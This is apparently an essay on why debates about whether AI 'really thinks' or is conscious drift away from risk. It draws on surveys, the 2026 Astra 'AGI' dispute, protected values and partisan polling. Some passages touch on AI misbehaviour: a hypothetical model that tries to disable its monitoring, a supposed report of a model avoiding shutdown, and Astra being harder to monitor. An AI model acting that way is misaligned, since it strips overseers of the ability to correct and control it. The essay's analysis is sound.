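Alan Turing had declined to argue about this thirty years earlier. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He answered the objection that a machine might play well and feel nothing by saying that we can't check this for other people either, so we rely on the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

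The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in a 1984 talk that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but that submarines don't swim, and nobody inspects a submarine to check whether this is correct. A captain who wants to know whether a submarine threatens his ship asks about its speed and weapons.

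Dijkstra's submarine comparison works well for "think" but badly for "feel". Once we know how a submarine moves, whether it "swims" is only a question of wording, but a machine that suffers differs from one that doesn't, whatever words we use. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that we don't know which kind we are building, and that we will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before we find out. Someone estimating the risk of extinction can reasonably set the question aside, but doing so is much less reasonable when deciding how to treat the machines.

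### What researchers and the public believe

Few people have followed Turing's advice, and surveys find that most are willing to put a number on the hidden fact. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. By subjective experience they meant having a first-person point of view from which one perceives and feels things. These are the median answers:

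| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The researchers' average for 2024 was about 12%, compared with a median of 1%, because a minority gave much higher figures. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely we would be to recognise subjective experience in an AI that had it, the median answer in both groups was 60%.

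They also asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. In the public sample, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Many people therefore say that a hidden fact about experience affects how dangerous an AI system would be.

But the question didn't ask respondents to imagine two systems with equal capabilities, and many will have pictured the one with experiences as more advanced. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no capability on the list that most researchers thought required it. The public was therefore more likely than the researchers both to treat experience as a source of other abilities and to connect it with danger. We would expect this if people reason from a hidden common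 cause, although a comparison of only two groups is weak evidence.

Behaviour alone does little to persuade people that a machine is conscious. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* (Ladak and Caviola, 2025) reports five experiments with 3,455 participants, who imagined future AI systems that nobody could tell from humans by their behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, people rated these systems about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and rose most when it had started as a human and gradually turned into an AI while keeping its memories and other psychological traits.

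That resembles Keil's raccoon, which children judged by what it had been before the operation. But a more ordinary explanation is also possible: someone who keeps all their memories through a gradual change has probably kept their consciousness too. People also gave higher ratings when the AI had a physical body, when experts endorsed its consciousness and when they had formed an emotional connection with it. A body shouldn't matter much to a pure dualist. Many people gave the most advanced systems very low ratings, while others gave them very high ones.

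A survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming seems to show the opposite. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that most of the 300 people they surveyed in the US attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, especially those who used it more. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because someone who sees a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious can count as a believer in one survey and a sceptic in another.

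### Is Astra AGI?

A similar argument about a hidden kind began in September 2026 over artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

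Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Two people could agree on Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, and on why those scores differ, and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. The test puts an AI into simple games it has never seen, without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which remove that reasoning after every move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs. The president of the foundation that runs the test said that "we are not claiming that it is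 AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

People may often mean different things by "real" thinking. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that some people who use the term mean something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

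Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had made a related complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They wrote that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse ever better statistical approximations with "intelligence itself". That wording suggests a system could keep getting better at everything intelligence does and still lack intelligence. But most of their argument is easier to test. They say high scores on well-known tasks don't show that a system can cope with new ones. Marcus made the same point about Astra, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and anyone can check it by giving the model new tasks.

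Commercial motives explain part of the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). But marketing is a better explanation for companies' use of the label than for their critics' arguments about whether it is true.

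OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Under that definition, whether Astra is AGI is an empirical question, and the answer should affect estimates of risk. Without an agreed definition, the label adds nothing to what we already know about the model. Fried reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also found it harder to monitor. Both facts matter for risk, whatever we call the model. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's announcement.

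### When a hidden nature is real

Essentialists are sometimes right. Gold and pyrite can look alike, but every gold atom has 79 protons, and this hidden fact explains why gold survives nitric acid and pyrite doesn't. Gelman credits essentialism with encouraging people to look past misleading appearances, as scientists do. But it also leads people to expect every tiger to share some inner property that makes it a tiger, when in fact species are distinguished by which populations interbreed. "Real thinking" might have a hidden nature, as gold does, but the feeling that it has one doesn't tell us whether it does.

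The number of protons in a metal's atoms is useful because chemists can determine it without watching what acid does to the metal, and can then use it to predict the result. An inner fact about an AI would be useful in the same way only if researchers could detect it without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and if it predicted what the system will do in new situations better than the system's past behaviour does.

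Researchers might look inside a group of AI systems with identical records on every safety test and find a certain pattern of activity in half of them. If the systems with the pattern tried to disable their monitoring 30% of the time in later trials, and the others 1% of the time, the pattern would be a hidden fact that anyone estimating the risk should want to know. OpenAI's chief scientist mentioned something similar when Astra came out. According to Fried, one of his suggestions for keeping track of such models was activation monitoring, which means watching a model's internal signals while it works.

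People could use the pattern without first deciding whether it was really thinking. If Ruth believes real thinking matters to the danger in the same way, Colin can ask her what a chatbot that really thought would do that this one won't. She might say it would notice when a plan was going wrong and look for a way round the people in charge. They could test the chatbot for that. If she can't name anything it would do differently, learning that this chatbot really thinks would give her no reason to fear it more.

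## Human uniqueness as a protected value

Ruth may not have danger in mind at all when she insists that the chatbot doesn't think. Colin had asked what her own brain does that is so different, and she could have heard him as saying that people are nothing special. Someone who cares deeply about human uniqueness would want to answer that before discussing the odds of extinction.

Psychologists call a value protected, or sacred, when people refuse to trade it against other values and feel that even weighing it against them is wrong. The best-known experiments on such values are about votes, children and human organs, not AI.

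### Babies, votes and a liver

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports a study of 127 students recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The researchers identified 90 of them as clear libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged 14 kinds of deal. Five were ordinary, such as buying a house or paying a doctor. The other nine, which psychologists call taboo trade-offs, put a price on something the law does not allow people to sell, such as votes, organs for transplant or the right to adopt an orphan.

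The students said whether each deal should be allowed, how angry it made them, and what they thought of a person who would permit it. Their outrage averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the ordinary ones, though the libertarians hardly minded either kind.

The students could also volunteer to help fight an invented proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half were asked before they read the list of deals, and half afterwards. Those who had already read the list were more willing to help, at 5.68 out of 7 compared with 4.35 among liberals, and 5.46 compared with 4.48 among conservatives. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They suggest that people feel tainted by merely thinking about such deals and want to show where they stand. They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that the list made the law seem more likely to pass.

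In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once, 3.43 when he saved Johnny after long thought, and 5.71 when he thought for a long time and chose the hospital. So people held his hesitation against him even when he did what they wanted. In another version, Robert had to choose between Johnny and a second sick boy, and people thought better of him for taking his time.

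### Protected and strongly held

A value is protected if no amount of something else would be enough to trade for it and if even asking about the exchange seems wrong. A man who loves his house might turn down $1 million for it and accept $3 million, so the strength of a value doesn't show whether it is protected. If someone offers him $1 million for his daughter, raising the offer to $3 million only makes it worse, and he would think less of himself if he stopped to consider it. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), note that people find such questions morally offensive as well as hard to answer.

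People are often less absolute than they sound. According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), they may accept a taboo trade-off when someone describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two things that both matter. For example, someone who is appalled that Robert would weigh a child against money might reconsider on hearing that the money would buy equipment to keep other children alive.

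Protected values also cause problems for the test of asking people for their risk estimate twice, because the test requires them to suppose that the other side is right. Some suppositions are themselves taboo. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of supposing that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary to raise him alone. In their fifth experiment, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject suppositions that applied everyday causes to Bible stories. Someone who feels the same way about human uniqueness might refuse to suppose that a chatbot thinks, or might say "10% either way" to get rid of the question. Ruth gave both estimates without objecting, so if she holds this value at all, she probably holds it less strongly than that.

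### Hearing "it thinks" as a demotion

Human uniqueness may be a protected value for some people. They believe that humans have a special worth because of something only humans have, such as reason, creativity or a soul. If a machine can think, it has some of what that worth rests on, so they hear "it thinks" as "you matter less than you thought". For them, leaving that remark unanswered to discuss whether the machine can break into power stations would be like Robert hesitating over Johnny. They therefore argue about thinking first, and the discussion may never reach risk.

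Alan Turing described a similar reaction in 1950. He considered the objection that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. He expected it to appeal most to intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do, and suggested that they needed consolation more than refutation. The CUNY Graduate Center's 2026 blog post *There is a question more important than "Does AI have consciousness?"* makes the modern version of this claim, calling the obsession with machine consciousness a "defensive maneuver" to keep humans at the top, but offers no evidence.

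If the claim is right, people who don't hold the value should be puzzled that others get upset. Colin may be like the libertarians in Tetlock's study. He thought he was making an interesting point about brains and can't see why Ruth is annoyed.

### Robots that look like people

Some of the evidence comes from research on robots. Earlier studies had found that people dislike it when another group becomes too similar to their own. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten asked whether humans as a whole react to robots in the same way. They used photographs of three kinds of robot. Mechanical robots looked nothing like people, humanoids had a head and limbs but were plainly machines, and androids closely copied the human body.

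In the first study, 182 Italians each saw one robot and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about the damage it might do to humans. In the second, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They also rated how much each kind blurred the boundary between humans and machines.

| Kind of robot | Damage to humans (first study) | Blurs the boundary (second study) | Damage to humans (second study) |
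|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 1.73 | 2.78 |
| Humanoid | 2.62 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Android | 3.23 | 4.47 | 4.16 |

The more a robot looked like a person, the more damage people expected from it, and their ratings of how much the robots blurred the boundary between humans and machines statistically accounted for part of the difference. Ferrari and colleagues cite a Japanese study with a similar result. But in the first study, even the androids' average rating for expected damage was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average people disagreed that these robots would do damage.

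Another result fits poorly with the idea that "it thinks" is what threatens people. Participants credited androids with slightly more capacity for feeling, but how human the robots looked, rather than this difference, explained why participants expected more damage from them. Photographs may be a poor test, though, because they show a robot's face but almost nothing about its mind. A chatbot has no face, so it could blur the boundary between humans and machines only through what it writes.

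A robot's abilities also seem to affect how threatening people find it. Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) found that people saw an android as more of a threat than a less humanlike robot when they read that it could outperform humans, but not when the description didn't mention its abilities.

### Threats to status and threats to survival

Ferrari's study used four statements about damage: that the robot lessens the value of human existence, could harm relations between people, could easily be used for evil, and will soon control humans. The first is about status, meaning the rank or worth of humans compared with other things, while the last is much closer to survival. Averaging the answers can give the same score to someone who feels belittled by robots and someone who expects robots to take over. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale mixes different fears, although they found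 that the answers were closely related.

Threats to human status and threats to human safety can easily occur separately. A program that composed better music than any human, but could do nothing else, would hurt our status without endangering anyone. A crude program that shut down a country's electricity in winter could kill thousands of people and leave our status unchanged.

For *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the others that the robots could only follow them. They then asked separately about "realistic" threats to human jobs, resources and safety, and about identity threats to what makes humans distinct.

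The supposedly autonomous robots raised both kinds of threat. They also made people more negative about robots in general and more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these attitudes, but the realistic ones were often stronger. This suggests that concern for human uniqueness is part of why people dislike autonomous machines, but often the smaller part. People who read about the autonomous Corion may also have worried about safety, which is reasonable when a robot can ignore commands. Realistic threats include losing a job as well as physical harm, however, so the comparison isn't quite between status and survival.

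People often describe a threat to human status in the language of a threat to human survival. Suppose a translator reads that publishers are using AI for novels and says, "This is the end of humanity." If a friend asks her what the world will look like in 2100, she may describe a planet full of healthy people who no longer make anything worth reading. Her fear is about status. A researcher who replies with evidence that AI systems are easy to switch off is answering a claim she didn't make, and she will probably find the reply irrelevant.

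An objection that sounds like a matter of principle can also rest on a prediction. Someone who says "No machine should ever decide who lives and who dies" may seem to be defending human dignity, but may object because they expect machines to shoot the wrong people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, included a very similar statement in its measure of principled opposition to autonomous weapons. According to the paper, measuring opposition that depends on consequences requires different questions, which vary the weapon's accuracy, its legality or the harm to civilians. If someone would accept a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, their objection was about survival rather than dignity.

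### Moving the boundary

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied what people do when machines become more like them. They had noticed that conversations about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that Monin also kept hearing people dismiss each new advance as "not real intelligence", only mimicry and pattern matching.

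Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do to some degree, such as using language, using logic and remembering. The other ten, such as holding beliefs, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second ten.

About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or how remarkable trees are, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Santoro and Monin found the same thing in further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all. In one of them, they simply told people that AI was improving.

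Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade logic, language and the other attributes that AI shares, but this didn't happen. People determined to protect human uniqueness by any means might be expected to downgrade those attributes as well as upgrade the ones AI lacks. Reading about AI may instead have drawn people's attention to the differences without making them feel threatened, just as comparing a whale with a fish makes you notice that the whale breathes air. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and in their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

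Other experiments, reported in *AI induced dehumanization* and described by PsyPost, found that a humanlike machine can lower people's view of humans. After seeing a robot dance and show emotion, people viewed others as less human if the robot's other abilities were roughly at a human level, but as more human if those abilities were superhuman. The contrast that Santoro and Monin found may therefore depend on the machine seeming to belong to a clearly different category from humans.

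If people do defend the boundary between humans and machines by moving it, this could help explain which questions about minds they argue about. Once a machine can play chess, use language and solve problems, mostly inner life, such as love, happiness and belief, remains on the human side. The argument then shifts from whether the machine can reason to whether it feels anything, which has much less bearing on what it can do. The debate could therefore drift further from risk as machines become more capable. This is only a guess, because Santoro and Monin measured what people think is essential to humans, not what they argue about.

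### Denial and refusal

The same value can lead people to opposite conclusions about AI. Nadia and Felix are both translators, and both believe that only a human can truly translate a poem. Nadia concludes that machines don't really translate, or really think, and that warnings about a takeover are silly. Felix concludes that machines shouldn't translate poems and that governments should ban them. Nadia's p(doom) is close to zero because she can't imagine a mere machine defeating humans. Felix gives a high figure if asked, but he would want the ban whether it were 50% or one in a million.

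Felix's attitude seems to be fairly common among people who oppose AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint based on surveys about several uses of AI, most participants did not oppose its use, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a later summary, which adds that people's views of AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions reflected a single general attitude. The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found a level of moral language about AI comparable to that about vaccines and genetically modified food.

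An objection that people say they would hold however large the benefits has one of the marks of a protected value. It is less clear that they mean it, since people often give way on other taboo trade-offs. They may also not believe in the safe and beneficial AI that the question asks them to imagine. And they may be protecting something other than human uniqueness. Someone who would reject AI art whatever its benefits could be defending artists whose work the companies used without permission.

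Religious objections show the same difficulty. Participants in the research for *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) were uneasy about bringing AI into an intimate relationship with God. Some felt that a tool called Daily Thankful took over their reflection on the day, and felt morally judged by another tool's prompts. They feared that their spiritual experience would become less authentic. This is an objection to using a machine where it doesn't belong, and a person could make it without feeling that AI lowers the rank of humanity.

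Other evidence suggests that many people do weigh risks and benefits. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) describes German data on 71 uses of AI, in which perceived risks and benefits explained a very high proportion of the variation in how people valued each use. Benefits mattered more than risks. This counts against the idea that most people treat AI as taboo, although someone who finds a use of AI repugnant may convince themselves that it is risky and useless.

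### A direct test

These studies make it plausible that some people feel that AI threatens human uniqueness. They are weaker evidence that this feeling changes anyone's p(doom), or that it makes a question about machine minds feel decisive. Ferrari, Złotowski, Santoro and their colleagues measured unease, opposition to research and beliefs about human nature. People could have all of these attitudes and still estimate the risk of extinction on other grounds.

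An experiment to settle this would have to challenge people's belief in human uniqueness without changing what they know about the machine. Researchers would first identify participants who hold human uniqueness as a protected value by asking whether any benefit could justify giving it up and whether the question itself is offensive. Everyone could then read the same description of an AI system, including its test results and safeguards. Afterward, half would read a commentator who says the system proves that nothing sets humans apart, and the other half would read one who says humans keep their special worth whatever machines can do.

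Participants would then estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, first supposing that the system really thinks and then that it doesn't. They would also rate from 0 to 10 how much the question matters to the size of the risk. Finally, they would choose whether to talk next with a partner about whether the system thinks or about how it did in its safety tests. That choice would show whether people feel they have to deal with the demotion first.

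Suppose both groups put the risk at 10% whether or not the system thinks, but the group that read that nothing sets humans apart rates the question at 8, compared with the other group's 5, and usually chooses to discuss thinking. The threat to status would then have made the question feel decisive without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. If that group instead put the risk at 16% if the system thinks and 4% if it doesn't, the threat would have changed how they judge the risk, even though they know no more about the system than the other group. In either case, the effect should be largest among people who treat human uniqueness as a protected value and close to zero among people like Colin. If it were the same for everyone, some other explanation would be more likely.

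Interviewers could also adapt a method that Tetlock used with opponents of markets in organs and adoption rights. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes how he asked people for their reasons, then changed the proposal to see whether they objected because of the proposal's consequences. An interviewer could ask Ruth to suppose that everyone, including Colin, agrees that people matter more than chatbots and always will. If she then no longer minds whether the chatbot thinks, her half-hour argument with Colin was about the worth of people.

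## Answers as marks of group membership

If everyone agrees that people matter more than chatbots and Ruth still can't let the question go, she may be defending her place among people who think as she does. In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), the programmer and investor Paul Graham asked why arguments about religion on internet forums are so useless when arguments about baking aren't. Part of his answer is that people feel they need some expertise to comment on a programming language, but none to comment on religion or politics.

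Graham also considered whether people argue badly about such questions because the questions have no definite answers. He rejected this because people argue just as badly about political questions that do have definite answers, such as how much a policy will cost. He concluded that people argue worst about whatever they count as part of themselves, and that the more labels they have for themselves, the dumber the labels make them. The topics that people argue badly about therefore depend on who is arguing. Citizens of two countries may quarrel over a battle between them, but nobody would know which side to take over a battle in the Bronze Age.

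### What a wrong answer costs

Graham relied on his own observations, but psychologists have studied a similar idea called identity-protective cognition, which means assessing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in one's group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why people might do this. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a person whose friends think that opinion is wrong could lose their trust or even lose work. It can therefore make sense for each person to believe what their group believes, although a society in which everyone does so will handle its risks badly. Kahan and colleagues add that few factual questions become marks of group membership. For example, Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics work.

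In 2013 they tested the idea on 1,111 US adults. Some participants saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream, and others from an invented study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The results came as a table of four numbers, and a quick look at them suggested the wrong answer. In an example table from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Gun control looks bad because 223 is the biggest number. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better.

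Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. In the skin cream version, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. In the gun control version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side than when it suited the other, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. People seemed to use their skill to check the quick answer only when they disliked it.

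The finding about numeracy has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave the same kind of table to 2,355 people from a nationally representative US panel, on five topics including gun control and immigration. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numerate people did better whether it suited them or not. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, partly replicated the finding with 746 Western Europeans on the topic of immigration, reporting a motivated numeracy effect but no extra polarisation among the most numerate. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans. So political identity probably biases how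 people read evidence, but the effect is modest, appears only on some topics, and isn't reliably stronger among people who are good with numbers.

Even the remaining bias may come from prior beliefs rather than loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that these experiments often change several things at once. A result that suits someone's politics usually also fits what they already believed, and people with different prior beliefs can respond differently to the same evidence without any wish to please their friends.

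Suppose an AI company reports that its model tried to avoid being switched off. Before reading the report, Ruth and Colin both think it 20% likely that such behaviour is common. Ruth thinks the company would publish the report 80% of the time if the behaviour were common and 20% of the time if it weren't, so she raises her estimate to 50%. Colin thinks AI companies like alarming publicity and would publish it 60% of the time either way, so he stays at 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the company, though an observer might accuse either of them of tribalism.

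Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by accounting for what participants already believed about each topic. The political gap shrank only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Prior beliefs therefore don't seem to explain the whole gap, although a short questionnaire may not capture them fully.

### "Just autocomplete" and "digital mind"

An answer to "does it think?" can show which camp a speaker belongs to. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which also discussed language models' bias and environmental impact. Someone who uses the phrase today may just be describing how a chatbot produces text, but many listeners will take them for a critic of the AI companies. "Just autocomplete" suggests that the speaker thinks the fuss about AI is overblown, while "digital mind" suggests that they expect machines to far surpass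 us and either fear this or look forward to it.

These are guesses about how people hear the phrases. Researchers could check them by showing people two versions of an interview that differ only in the phrase and asking them to infer the speaker's views on regulating AI.

Such guesses would often be wrong. When Ruth says the chatbot only strings words together, she sounds like someone who dismisses the danger, though she puts the risk at 10%. Colin says the chatbot thinks, which makes him sound more worried than he is.

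Still, speakers who know how a phrase will sound have reason to be careful with it. Many people who worry about extinction believe a machine can be dangerous without thinking as we do, so they could accept "just autocomplete" without changing their estimates of the risk. But saying "yes, it only predicts words" in a public debate sounds like admitting that the danger is science fiction, and their colleagues may ask why they are helping the other side.

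People who dismiss the danger have often heard exaggerated claims about AI, and they are right to ask for evidence. One of them might be impressed by how well a chatbot explains a contract. If he says it understands the contract, his friends may think he has fallen for the advertising, even though he still expects engineers to keep such systems under control.

Others put present harms first. They work on problems such as biased hiring software and fake sexual images, and they argue that talk about machine minds takes attention away from the victims and the companies responsible. To them, "the system understands the applications" can sound like an excuse for the employer who bought the system. But software that understood every job application could still reject people unfairly, and the employer would still be responsible.

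People who want faster development point out that delay has victims too, such as patients who die before AI helps find a cure. Some of them like to call AI a mind when they describe what it could achieve, but they may be much less willing to say that it has wants of its own, because that gives their opponents a reason to slow development. Calling AI "just autocomplete" doesn't help them either, because it makes the promised cures sound unlikely.

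More evidence about chatbots may not help if the disagreement is really about something else. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss how specific attitudes differ from the worldviews underneath them. They suggest that appealing to the protection of God's creation may persuade a conservative about climate policy more easily than criticising economic growth would. Similarly, a chatbot's exam results probably won't sway someone who says "stochastic parrot" because they distrust large companies.

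### Party, profession and employer

Polls can show whether views of AI risk follow group membership, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
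| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. The views of moderates in both parties have not changed significantly.

Fear of extinction has divided people in a similar way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) asked a different question in April 2025 and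 found a smaller gap. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, they report that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten humanity's future. Because the questions differ, the two polls don't measure a trend.

Other results look much less partisan. In a July 2026 summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. When nearly everyone agrees, the parties can't differ much. The gap reappears with a stricter question. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

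The parties swapped places within five years, which lasting differences in values can't easily explain but cues from leaders might. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans.

Other explanations don't involve loyalty. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Someone who thinks the government is neglecting safeguards has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Younger people, who lean Democratic, also have more to fear from AI taking entry-level jobs. These poll questions were about concern and risk, so they can't show whether answers to "does it think?"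 have become a mark of party membership.

Profession is harder to judge. In a separate YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. But the question covered every technology, and many people in the industry have nothing to do with AI. In Field's survey, the tool and agent camps partly matched professions, because almost all the safety researchers were worried. Their colleagues may have influenced them, or they may have chosen the job because they were already worried.

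Some staff at AI companies want the option of slowing AI development, which they should oppose if people simply believed what suited their employers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the letter's aim as being able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the signers.

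Many of the signers would presumably lose money if their companies grew more slowly, so the letter is good evidence that views don't simply follow the employer's interest. But signing it didn't necessarily mean defying an employer, since OpenAI published a statement supporting the letter's aim, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why a company might want a slowdown that also binds its rivals but be unwilling to pause alone. The signers also volunteered, so they may not be typical employees, and some may have signed out of loyalty to worried colleagues.

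Another letter put its signers more clearly at odds with their employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time. However, the letter was about surveillance and weapons, so it is weak evidence of anyone's p(doom).

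### What makes a good badge

A belief can mark a side only if the other side rejects it. About 8 in 10 Americans say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), so someone who says this at a dinner party reveals very little about themselves. If they say that chatbots are conscious, the other guests will soon start guessing what else they believe.

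Questions about machine minds also meet Graham's condition that anyone can join in, because Ruth can argue about whether a chatbot thinks without looking anything up. The subject bears on how people see themselves, especially if they value human uniqueness.

A question that never gets settled can mark group membership for longer, because nobody has to back down. If a group insisted that no AI would copy itself by 2030, a single test could prove all its members wrong, but there is no agreed test for whether AI can really think. Graham was right that people also have tribal arguments over questions with definite answers. Gun control either reduces crime or it doesn't, and Americans still divide over it.

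Group membership explains public arguments better than private ones like Ruth and Colin's in the kitchen. They had no audience, and neither would have lost a friend or a job by conceding. Ruth might still have felt disloyal to her side, but if that was why the question mattered to her, it should have mattered much more with her colleagues listening.

### Trusting peers

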